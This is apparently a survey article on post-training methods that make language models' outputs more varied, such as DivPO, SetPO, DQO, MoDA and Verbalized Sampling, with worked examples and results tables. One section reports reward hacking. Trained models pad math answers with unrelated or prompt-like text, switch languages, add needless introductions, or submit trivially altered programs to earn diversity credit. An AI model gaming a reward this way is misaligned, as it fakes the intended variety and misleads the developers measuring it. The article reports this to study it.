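Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), keep the ordinary DPO loss and change which pairs it compares. Soft Preference Learning does the reverse, since it changes the objective and leaves the pairs alone. For each prompt, DivPO works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of responses from the model.
2. Score each one with a reward model.
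3. Put the responses near the top of the reward range in a good group and those near the bottom in a poor group.
4. Take the rarest response in the good group as the preferred one and the most common response in the poor group as the rejected one.
5. Train on this pair with DPO.

A setting ρ determines the size of the groups. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the good group contains all responses with rewards from 7 to 10, and the poor group contains all those from 0 to 3. At 0%, the method is ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses, and at 50%, the two groups cover the whole pool.

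Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of a response's rarity: how improbable it is under the model, how infrequent its words are within its group, and how rare a larger language model judges it to be when given the whole group.

Suppose the good group contains The Daily Grind, Daily Grind Coffee, Your Daily Grind and Harbour Coffee, and the poor group contains Coffee Shop, The Coffee Shop and a string of random letters. DivPO, using word frequency to measure diversity, prefers Harbour Coffee and rejects Coffee Shop. DPO would have preferred the highest-scoring name, probably one of the Daily Grind names, and rejected the random letters.

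When DivPO measures diversity by word frequency, it passes the copy test. A second copy of The Daily Grind makes the words in that name more common, which lowers its measured diversity, while a different name of the same quality would not. The copy also doesn't change the groups' boundaries, because these depend only on the highest and lowest rewards. When DivPO uses model probability instead, the copy has no effect, because a response's probability doesn't depend on the rest of the pool. Model probability can still reduce repetition, because the responses a policy repeats most are those it gives a high probability.

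### How much variety DivPO adds

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Before training, the model named more than 10% of the people Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people with each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of validly formatted responses. In the table, "fresh" means that training samples new responses as the policy changes. The DivPO rows use word frequency.

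| Model or training | Different attributes, average | Valid format | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% | 0.140 |
| DPO, fixed responses | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, fixed responses | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| DPO, fresh responses | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, fresh responses | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The 45.6% gain reported in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points between the two kinds of fresh training. In relative terms, DivPO produced more than six times as many different attributes as DPO. The gain over the untrained model is probably larger than the table shows, because that model had fewer than half as many valid responses and the share of different names tends to fall as a sample grows.

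Sampling fresh responses from the policy during training made its outputs less varied under DPO and more varied under DivPO. Once the policy begins to repeat itself, DPO also trains on repetitive responses, while DivPO can select them as the rejected responses.

Every valid response in this experiment had the same reward, so the good and poor groups were identical. Training therefore rejected common names just for being common. It never rejected badly formatted responses, so Lanchantin and colleagues had to add ordinary pairs of valid and invalid responses to keep quality from falling.

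In the next experiment, models wrote five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30% and model probability as the measure of rarity, DivPO's responses were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 responses from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times, while 16 responses from the DivPO model contained 58 and had the same average score.

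The 74.6% increase is in the diversity of these lists of words, although the abstract describes it as an increase in story diversity. The researchers then had the untrained Llama model write a paragraph from each list, and the gains were smaller for these full stories.

| Source of the five words | Different words in 16 stories | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 766 | 0.161 |
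| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At 30%, the stories had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's lists and a 2% lower quality score. At 50%, they had 30% more distinct words and a 7% lower quality score.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) measure how far each story deviates from the others written for the same prompt, and give a pair more weight in the loss when its preferred story deviates more. They apply this weighting to DPO and to ORPO, a related method that combines imitation and preference training in one stage.

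Suppose four stories about a new king are similar, with a distance of 0.2 between any two, and a fifth, set underwater, is 0.8 from each. Each of the four has an average distance of 0.35 from the other stories, and the fifth has an average of 0.8. A pair in which readers preferred the underwater story then counts 2.3 times as much as a pair in which they preferred one of the others. Adding a copy of one of the four would lower the original's average to 0.28 and leave the underwater story's at 0.8, so this method also passes the copy test.

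Unlike DivPO, the weighting never changes which story in a pair wins. An unusual story that readers disliked stays on the losing side.

Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories that were about as varied as a collection of human stories and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder reported a 23% gain in variety and a 5% loss in quality, as measured by a score based on Reddit. Given a prompt about a trembling king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the retrained model's stories included one about bear princes. A human evaluation supported the results.

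*Creative Priming* (2026) includes a comparison method that combines quality and rarity differently, multiplying a response's quality by its diversity and, optionally, by its distance from a reference model's responses. Multiplication works as a soft threshold on quality. A response with zero quality scores zero however unusual it is, but one with a quality of 0.3 and a diversity of 1 scores the same as one with a quality of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.5. A fixed quality threshold of 0.5 would exclude the lower-quality response.

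None of these methods can select a kind of response that the model never produces. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) therefore first trains the base model further on a varied collection of creative writing, then applies reinforcement learning. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) use instruction tuning instead of selected pairs, teaching a model to insert markers that switch it to a freer style, closer to a base model's, for part of a text. Annotators rated its stories as more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. This result measures judgments of creativity, not which set of stories the annotators would rather have.

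### Is rarity what people want?

A set can contain rare responses and still lack the variety people want. A river metaphor in unusual words may count as rare by model probability or word frequency, even though it repeats the most common idea. If a policy spreads its probability over 35 wordings of The Daily Grind, each wording may be less probable than Harbour Coffee, and DivPO could then prefer one of those wordings to Harbour Coffee. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods for concentrating on differences in wording, and use determinantal point processes to train for differences in meaning.

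*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* provides some evidence that this problem occurs in practice. It found that stories became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening, even when models were trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A preliminary explanation is that the reward contains hidden preferences, which training exploits and amplifies. Someone who reads a story every evening might notice a repeated emotional arc sooner than a repeated word.

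Rarity also depends on what the model produces, and some requests need common responses to stay common. A researcher who wants invented people to resemble a real population needs that population's common names to appear often. Training that rejects a name whenever it is common would make these names appear less often.

Rare responses are often rare because they are bad, a problem DivPO addresses with a quality threshold. But the threshold is relative to the pool. If all the responses are poor, the best of them still form the good group, and if all are good, some still end up in the poor group. The threshold also relies on the reward model. If annotators favour typical text, as Zhang and colleagues argue, a reward model trained on their preferences may score a good but unusual response too low to qualify.

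Even accurate rewards and a well-chosen threshold would not always identify the best addition to a slate. In the earlier example with two kinds of café owner, Harbour Coffee had an average value of 5.0, and a slate pairing it with The Daily Grind was worth 9.2. Suppose the model occasionally suggests a Latin name that every owner values at 4. It is the rarest name, but a slate pairing it with The Daily Grind would be worth only 7.6, so a threshold of 4.5 is correct to exclude it.

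Now suppose every owner values the Latin name at 5.5. Any threshold that admits Harbour Coffee also admits the Latin name, which DivPO selects because it is rarer. But a slate of The Daily Grind and the Latin name is worth 8.2, while one of The Daily Grind and Harbour Coffee is worth 9.2. Harbour Coffee adds more because the owners who dislike puns value it at 8, which can't be inferred from its rarity or its average reward.

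## Training on rewards computed over groups of responses

A developer can reward a response for what it adds to a slate by scoring the slate with and without that response. This requires several responses to the same prompt, which some common reinforcement learning methods already generate.

### How GRPO uses a group

One of these methods is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the baseline in several of the experiments described earlier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, set out how it works. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. A reward model or an automatic check gives each response i a reward rᵢ, and the program converts the reward into an advantage:

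Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and subtracts a KL penalty.

If two of four responses are correct, the average reward is 0.5, so the correct responses have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Older methods needed a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. Despite its name, GRPO still rewards each response separately and uses the other responses only for comparison.

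Suppose a prompt asks for a way to make 12 from the numbers 2, 4 and 6. Three responses give 2 + 4 + 6, and the fourth gives 4 × 6 ÷ 2. All four are correct, so all four rewards equal the average and every advantage is 0. The group affects the policy only through the KL penalty, although a developer who wants variety would most like to encourage the fourth response. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong.

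### Dividing one reward among several responses

Now suppose the developer rewards the group for its number of distinct correct answers, which is 2. The reward is for the whole group, but the training algorithm has to determine which responses to make more likely. Giving all four responses the same signal would work in the long run, because 4 × 6 ÷ 2 would appear more often in groups with high rewards. But it would take many groups to distinguish this pattern from chance.

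A quicker way is to remove each response in turn and see how much the reward falls:

- Without one of the three copies of 2 + 4 + 6, the group still has two distinct answers, so each copy contributes 2 − 2 = 0.
- Without 4 × 6 ÷ 2, the group has only one distinct answer, so that response contributes 2 − 1 = 1.

Subtracting the reward of the remaining three responses reduces the noise in the fourth response's signal without changing the average direction of training, because that reward doesn't depend on the fourth response.

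The contributions don't have to add up to the group's reward. Here they add up to 1, although the group's reward was 2. If the group had two copies of each answer, every contribution would be 0, since removing any one response would still leave both answers in the group.

In their notes on set reinforcement learning, Hamid and colleagues divide the reward differently. They form smaller groups from the sampled responses and subtract the average group reward from each group's reward. Each response gets the sum of these differences over the groups it belongs to. The four responses form six pairs. Three pairs contain two copies of 2 + 4 + 6 and have a reward of 1, and three are mixed and have a reward of 2, so the average is 1.5. Each copy belongs to two matching pairs and one mixed pair, so it gets −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. The other answer belongs to three mixed pairs and gets 1.5.

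Neither calculation helps if all four responses say 2 + 4 + 6, since every signal is then 0.

### Polychromic objectives

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give every member of a group the same signal. Their reward for a group is

f = average reward × diversity

where both factors lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, diversity is the share of distinct members, or 0 if all the members are alike. Three copies of 2 + 4 + 6 and one 4 × 6 ÷ 2 would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

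Because all the responses in a group share the signal, training also makes an unsuccessful attempt more likely when its group is varied and mostly successful. Hamid and colleagues want this, since a strategy that fails now may succeed after more practice. But the objective can also score a mostly wrong group above an entirely correct one. If diversity were measured by final answers, one correct answer and three different mistakes would score 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, while four identical correct answers would score 0. For a problem with one right answer, the developer would have to measure the variety of methods instead.

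The main tests used agents in small grid worlds rather than chatbots. The agents were told, for example, to open a red door and then go to a ball. Two attempts counted as distinct if they passed through different sets of rooms. Hamid and colleagues adapted PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to the new objective. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, which they ran both with and without a bonus for rarely tried actions.

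| Success rate | Before | PPO | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with bonus | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2% | 46.2% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 80.2% |
| Pickup | 21.4% | 33.4% | 39.8% | 56.0% | 63.2% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% | 32.2% | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.0% |
| Bosslevel | 20.6% | 38.8% | 33.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% |
| Four Rooms | 70.4% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 92.6% | 92.4% |

The polychromic version beat ordinary PPO on all five tasks, but on two of them REINFORCE with the bonus did about as well. These results show that rewarding variety can help an agent discover how to succeed, but not that anyone would value the variety itself.

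The method also has to restart the environment from the middle of an attempt and try several continuations. This is easy in a simulated grid but impossible in many real settings.

### Contributions measured with embeddings

For most requests, no program can count distinct correct answers. SetPO uses the similarity of embeddings instead. If m(y) is the average similarity of response y to the others in the group, the group's diversity is

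D(S) = average of −log(1 + m(y)) over y in S

SetPO measures the diversity of a group of responses S with a score D(S), which is higher when the responses have less in common. Each response's credit is the amount by which D(S) falls when that response is removed. SetPO adds λ times this credit to the response's GRPO advantage.

DQO, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, uses the determinant from determinantal point processes. It maximises

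sum of rewards + α · log det(L) − KL penalty

where L is the table of similarities between the responses' embeddings. Two exact copies make the determinant 0 and its logarithm minus infinity, which would disrupt training. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to every number on the table's diagonal. They then calculate each response's credit by removing it from the group:

log( det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) )

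Here I stands for the added 1s, and L₋ᵢ is the table without response i.

Suppose an embedding gives copies a similarity of 1 and the two different solutions a similarity of 0. The methods then give the four responses these signals:

| Method | Each 2 + 4 + 6 | 4 × 6 ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a correctness check | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct correct answers, removing each in turn | 0 | 1 |
| Distinct correct answers, totalled over pairs | −0.5 | 1.5 |
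| SetPO's credit | −0.11 | 0.31 |
| DQO's credit | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Every method except ordinary GRPO favours the unusual solution. How much they favour it depends on the embedding. If copies had a similarity of 0.9 and different solutions 0.7, as in the earlier example of metaphors for time, SetPO's credits would shrink to −0.02 for the copies and 0.05 for the unusual solution. A developer could compensate with a larger λ, but that would also amplify differences that don't matter.

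Neither credit depends on whether a response is correct. If only the response that differs from the others were wrong, SetPO would still give it a positive credit, but its GRPO advantage would be −1.73, and λ would have to exceed about 5.6 for the credit to outweigh that. If all four responses were wrong, the GRPO advantages would be 0 and the diversity credit alone would determine which mistakes became more common. On a hard problem, that could help the policy find a solution or only spread probability over more kinds of error.

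Li and colleagues describe SetPO as the first method with an explicit set-level diversity objective, although DQO appeared in 2025. They also contrast it with methods that compare responses in pairs, but D(S), like the determinant, is calculated entirely from pairwise similarities.

### Results for SetPO and DQO

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on grade-school problems, with six responses per prompt, and tested them on six sets of math problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, adding SetPO to GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy from 47.2% to 52.8%, and adding it to DAPO raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.8%. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, adding SetPO to GRPO raised accuracy from 15.4% to 21.6%. The results table misprints this 6.2-point gain as 8.2. Li and colleagues report that SetPO adds less than 10% to training time.

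Their best evidence on variety comes from Countdown, a task like the example above, in which a model must reach a target from a given set of numbers. When trained with seven responses per prompt, a GRPO model found at least two distinct correct solutions to 351 problems, and a SetPO model did so for 415. On those problems, the average number of distinct solutions rose from 2.3 with GRPO to 3.5 with SetPO. A program can verify these solutions, so mistakes could not inflate the counts.

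Chen and colleagues illustrate why the choice of diversity measure matters by asking models for a city to visit. They compared models trained with DQO, with ordinary GRPO, and with a version of DQO that rewarded the average distance between responses, sampling each model 100 times.

| Training | Cities recommended | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
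| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

An average distance can be high even if most responses are copies. Suppose two responses name one city, two name another, and the distance between the cities is 1. Four of the six pairs are then 1 apart, so the average is 0.67. Four different cities, each 0.6 from the others, average only 0.6. The determinant of the similarity matrix (where similarity is 1 minus distance) is higher for the four different cities, at 13.1 compared with 9, even with 1 added to each diagonal entry.

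In larger tests, Chen and colleagues trained small models on four kinds of task. On general instructions, DQO raised the average score from a reward model from 5.65 to 5.92, and the best score among ten responses from 8.39 to 8.74. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy on one attempt hardly changed (76.8% to 76.3%), but the share of problems solved within ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. An entropy bonus raised that share slightly more, to 92.6%, but lowered quality on general instructions.

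Chen and colleagues also derive an ideal distribution for DQO, in which the probability of each group of responses is proportional to a determinant that includes the responses' rewards. A group containing two exact copies has zero probability under this distribution. The policy can't match the distribution in general, because it draws each response independently and may produce the same one twice.

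### A learned test of sameness

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, which uses a learned test to sort the responses in a group into classes with the same meaning. Training then multiplies each response's diversity score by its quality score.

Suppose diversity is the share of other responses that fall in a different class. Each response of 2 + 4 + 6 would then score 1 × 1/3, and 4 × 6 ÷ 2 would score 1 × 1. A wrong answer would score 0 however unusual it was. If the test recognised all 35 wordings of The Daily Grind as one idea, rewording the pun would not raise its score. Inverse probability scaling also requires deciding which responses share an outcome, and a test like this could do that.

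Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat (a collection of chatbot conversations), produced better and more varied responses than models trained with GRPO. The advantage held when the researchers varied the sampling temperature. They measured quality by win rates on the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard benchmarks, and variety by counting distinct meanings and distinct word sequences.

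### Numbered roles and a quality gate

A developer can reduce repetition between draws by giving each draw a different instruction. MoDA, a method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. The model can then learn to always suggest The Daily Grind as role 1 and Harbour Coffee as role 2. Without a role number, the model is meant to respond normally.

During training, six roles answer each prompt, and each response gets

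reward = quality + gate × distance to the most similar other response + penalties

with weights on the first two terms. Using the closest response means that a copy earns nothing for diversity, even if the rest of the group is very different. The penalties apply to excessive length, answering in the wrong language, and formatting errors.

The gate is 1 if a response's quality reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the researchers score five responses from the starting model and calculate

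threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

If the scores range from 2 to 7 with an average of 5, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. Unlike DivPO's threshold, it doesn't fall when the policy's current responses are all poor. But in this example a response can earn a diversity reward while scoring well below the starting model's average.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts and compared it with versions trained using DivPO and DARLING. The table shows average variety over four open-ended tasks, and accuracy on seven general-ability tests taken without role numbers. The first measure of variety is the distance between embeddings, and the second comes from a classifier trained to recognise different responses.

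| Model | Embedding distance | Classifier | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no written reasoning | 0.164 | 0.427 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, its original data | 0.229 | 0.439 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, MoDA's data | 0.312 | 0.477 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 0.453 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 0.482 | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning | 0.174 | 0.438 | 75.8% |
| DivPO | 0.218 | 0.448 | 71.7% |
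| MoDA | 0.695 | 0.552 | 76.8% |

Without written reasoning, MoDA raised the embedding distance by 155% but the classifier's score by only 13%. The two scales may not be comparable, but a larger gain in embedding distance is unsurprising because MoDA trained directly on distances between embeddings. The role numbers alone did not produce the whole gain, since the trained model's embedding distance was 77% higher than the starting model's with the same role prompts.

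*Forty Shades of Blue* reports that MoDA improves both quality and variety on open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat. But the "quality" figure for those requests is accuracy on general tests, which is weak evidence of whether the varied responses were any good. The other three open-ended tasks have their own quality scores, which were often lower after training. With written reasoning, quality on a novelty benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%, even though the average over the seven general tests rose.

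When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best books, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had "night" or "midnight" in the title, and one of them, the recent crime novel *The Night Fire*, is a doubtful answer.

### Pass@k as a reward for a group

Pass@k is the average of a very simple set-level reward, which is 1 if any of k responses is correct and 0 otherwise. If a policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, then

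pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the total probability of all correct answers. A policy that always gives 2 + 4 + 6 and one that picks at random between the two solutions both have a pass@k of 1, so the reward does not favour variety among correct answers.

On a single problem, training on pass@k pushes the policy in the same direction as training on ordinary accuracy and changes only the size of the step. If p is the probability that a response is correct, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. With k at 4, this factor is 3.4 when p is 5%, 0.5 when p is 50%, and 0.004 when p is 90%. If ordinary training would increase the lead of the more common of two correct answers, training on pass@k would too.

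For example, removing any one of the four responses leaves three correct answers, so each response contributes 0, including 4 × 6 ÷ 2. If only one of the four were correct, that response would contribute 1.

Pass@k shifts training from easy problems to hard ones. It can also reward variety when the policy can't distinguish problems that need different answers. Suppose half the patients with a certain description have appendicitis and half have a kidney stone. A policy that always diagnoses appendicitis is right for half the patients, however many attempts it gets. A policy that gives each diagnosis half the time is equally accurate on one attempt but finds the right diagnosis 75% of the time with two. The café owner's slate benefits from variety for the same reason.

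### One response that contains the whole set

Two independent attempts at the diagnosis fail a quarter of the time because both may give the same wrong answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, avoid this by training a model to list several answers in one response. For a list of K answers, the reward is

number of listed answers that belong to the set of correct answers

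If only one answer is correct, this rewards a list for containing it anywhere, like pass@k.

The formula adds up separate scores, so three copies of one correct diagnosis would earn as much as three different correct diagnoses. A format reward prevents this by requiring the answers to be distinct.

Credit is easy to assign because GRPO can compare whole lists, but the signal is coarse. If a list contains two correct diagnoses and one incorrect one, GRPO reinforces all three equally.

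Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model had to list illnesses consistent with a patient's symptoms. In HotPotQA-Modified, it had to answer factual questions with some of the necessary information removed, and in MBPP, it had to solve short programming problems. They compared this model with one trained to give a single answer, which they either sampled three times or prompted for three answers at once.

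| Task and method | Correct answers | Tokens used | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, three samples | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| Diagnosis, asked for a list | 0.67 | 695 | 42% |
| Diagnosis, trained on lists | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |
| Questions, three samples | 0.17 | 1,466 | 19% |
| Questions, asked for a list | 0.23 | 551 | 17% |
| Questions, trained on lists | 0.27 | 544 | 19% |
| Programs, three samples | 0.98 | 512 | 29% |
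| Programs, asked for a list | 0.95 | 695 | 35% |
| Programs, trained on lists | 1.35 | 235 | 49% |

The last column is the accuracy of the first answer on a list, or of one sample chosen at random. The first column is labelled an average number per set. The paper's formula divides that number by three, but the programming figures exceed 1, so at least those figures must be counts.

Training on lists increased the number of correct answers on every task. In diagnosis, it also lowered the accuracy of the first answer from 50% to 42%. A doctor who wants to consider every plausible illness might accept that loss, but someone who reads only the first answer would be worse off.

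Puri and colleagues also trained a version that attaches a confidence to each answer, such as 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. Its reward falls with the squared error of these confidences. In diagnosis, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy for whole lists fell from 0.13 to 0.02. On the factual questions, the gap stayed large, at 0.44, because the model's confidences tended to add up to 100% even though most lists did not contain the right answer.

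### How policies earn diversity rewards without useful variety

A policy can get credit for variety by adding irrelevant text. When Chen and colleagues rewarded responses to math problems for a correct final answer and for diversity, the model learned to solve the problem and then write something unrelated. For example, after correctly working out that Gretchen had 110 coins, it started on a question about powers of 5. The correctness check covered only the final answer to the original problem, and the extra text made the responses' embeddings differ more.

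Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt. The model then added text that resembled the prompt. For example, after answering a question about Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented another question about walking Bobby's dog. The researchers solved the problem by using a reward model that scores the whole response, although style can affect its scores.

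Policies could also earn MoDA's diversity rewards by switching languages, so the method includes a penalty for it. With another starting model, GLM-4-9B, the trained model added needless introductions such as "As a model...", because the reward model scored long responses higher. Quality on the novelty benchmark fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and removing the introductions recovered less than half of the loss.

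Rules that require distinct answers are also easy to satisfy superficially. Puri and colleagues count two programs as distinct if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differ. In one of their examples, three programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first converts both numbers to text and compares the lengths, and the second repeatedly divides by ten. The third uses the same method as the first but stores the text in variables before comparing the lengths, which is enough for it to count as distinct.

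Too much weight on diversity lowers quality even without such tricks. When Chen and colleagues reduced the number on the diagonal from 1 to 0.1, which penalizes copies much more heavily, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 69% to 96% and the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. MoDA's developers removed the gate and added quality and diversity together. A low weight on diversity then had little effect, while weights of 10 and 100 increased variety but reduced accuracy when the model answered in its numbered roles.

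### Who judged the sets?

Automatic judgments are enough for some tasks. A program can verify that two arithmetic solutions are correct and different, and the diagnosis lists came with reference answers. These checks establish that a second solution exists, but not whether a user would want it.

Open-ended responses are harder to judge. The results for DARLING and MoDA rely on automatic measures, and Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the variety of mathematical solutions from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues instead asked people to compare sets. For each of 18 prompts, participants saw four responses from DQO and four from the baseline, and scored from 0 to 1 how strongly they thought DQO's were more diverse. The average was 0.66, and no prompt scored below 0.5.

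Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model can stand in for people in judging diversity because its judgments correlate highly with theirs. In the published scores, the model's ratings and people's ratings mostly agree on which set is more diverse. But their correlation across the 18 prompts is only about 0.41, so the model poorly predicts how much more diverse people find one set than another.

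The participants also judged only which set was more diverse, not which they preferred. The difference matters for the short stories, where the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave DQO 0.8 for diversity and the baseline 0.4. Its explanation described DQO's stories as mostly about retired people looking back on their lives, varying mainly in the characters' names and professions. A parent who wants a different story every evening might not count those as different.

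## Asking a trained model for several responses at once

A café owner who wants five names can send the same request five times or ask once for a list of five. With separate requests, the model writes each name without seeing the others. If it suggests The Daily Grind 90% of the time, all five names will be The Daily Grind 59% of the time. In a list, each name depends on the ones before it:

P(y₁, …, y₅ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y₅ | x, y₁, …, y₄)

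Without further training, the same model can therefore list The Daily Grind first nearly every time and almost never repeat it second.

### Separate requests, lists and running lists

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of getting several solutions to a problem. Parallel sampling means sending the model the same request several times. Enumeration means asking once for several different solutions. Iterative sampling means asking for one new solution at a time while showing the model its earlier ones.

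They tested five Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. To measure variety in method as well as wording, they had a larger model reduce each solution to arithmetic steps such as 9 × 2 = 18, then divided the number of different steps by the total. These are the averages over the five models:

| Method | Solutions obtained | Different word sequences | Different steps | Accuracy | At least one correct |
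|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 4.7 | 41% | 36% | 91% | 94% |
| Enumeration | 3.1 | 70% | 61% | 87% | 89% |
| Iterative | 4.8 | 65% | 63% | 85% | 89% |

Troshin and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but they didn't fix how many solutions the model should enumerate, and it produced fewer than parallel sampling did. This inflates enumeration's variety scores, since two identical solutions would score 50% and five would score 20%. Iterative sampling is a fairer comparison because it produced as many solutions as parallel sampling, and its solutions still had far more varied steps.

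Accuracy usually stayed close to that of parallel sampling, with two exceptions. Qwen3-14B fell from 94% to 73% with iterative sampling, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 89% to 73% with enumeration. Some of this loss may come from answers the program failed to read. For all five models, parallel sampling was the most likely to produce at least one correct answer. These models already solve most grade-school problems, so a second method has little chance to help.

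The methods also differ in time and compute. Parallel requests can run at the same time, while each iterative request has to wait for the previous one to finish. Enumeration needs only one request, and a model that reasons before answering can use the same reasoning for the whole list.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which the prompt tells the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and give a numerical probability for each. Another version asks for unusual responses, each with a probability below 0.10. Lowering that threshold generally increased variety. The model writes the probabilities as ordinary text, so they are estimates and may not match the probabilities the network assigns.

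They tested the method on models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For each of 100 prompts per task, they collected 30 responses, in six lists of five. Variety is embedding distance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality out of 100. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Task and measure | One response per request | List of five | List with probabilities |
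|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, variety | 22.3% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Stories, quality | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, variety | 30.0% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

The reported gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times compares the last column with the first. Asking for a plain list accounts for 59% of that gain on stories, 66% on poems and 85% on jokes, so by this measure the list contributes more to the gain than the probabilities do.

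Human ratings partly disagreed with the embedding measure. Annotators rated pairs of responses from one model per task, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the average was 1.83 with separate requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities, so the list again accounted for most of the increase. For stories, the averages were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, in the same order. People saw almost no extra variety in the plain lists of stories, although the embedding measure for the same model, DeepSeek-R1, had risen from 24.8% to 41.8%. The human results are rough because each task had only ten topics.

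Quality also changed more for some individual models than the averages suggest. On poems, it fell from 48.7 to 41.5 for Llama 3.1 70B and rose from 60.6 to 69.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Larger models generally gained more variety and lost less quality. Telling the models to reason before writing the list with probabilities raised average variety on poems to 25.8% and average quality to 64.7.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's variety. That figure comes only from poems written by one model, Tulu 3 70B after DPO. The base model's variety was 45.4%. After DPO, the trained model's variety was 10.8% with separate requests and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling.

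In another experiment, they measured how useful a whole set of questions was for training. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions by each method, a third model solved them, and the researchers trained three small models on the solutions. The small models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 36.1% with questions from lists with probabilities. Variety therefore had a practical benefit, measured by accuracy rather than by anyone's opinion of the questions.

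### Do different prompts collapse to different modes?

Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse partly to annotators' preference for typical text, and argue that their prompt avoids it because different prompts collapse to different modes. Suppose a policy gives only its most likely response to any prompt. It always answers a request for one joke with the same joke, and a request for five with the same list. If a program picks from that list at random, each joke comes up 20% of the time. If the list also gives a probability for each joke, the program can sample according to those probabilities instead, which could match the base model's distribution.

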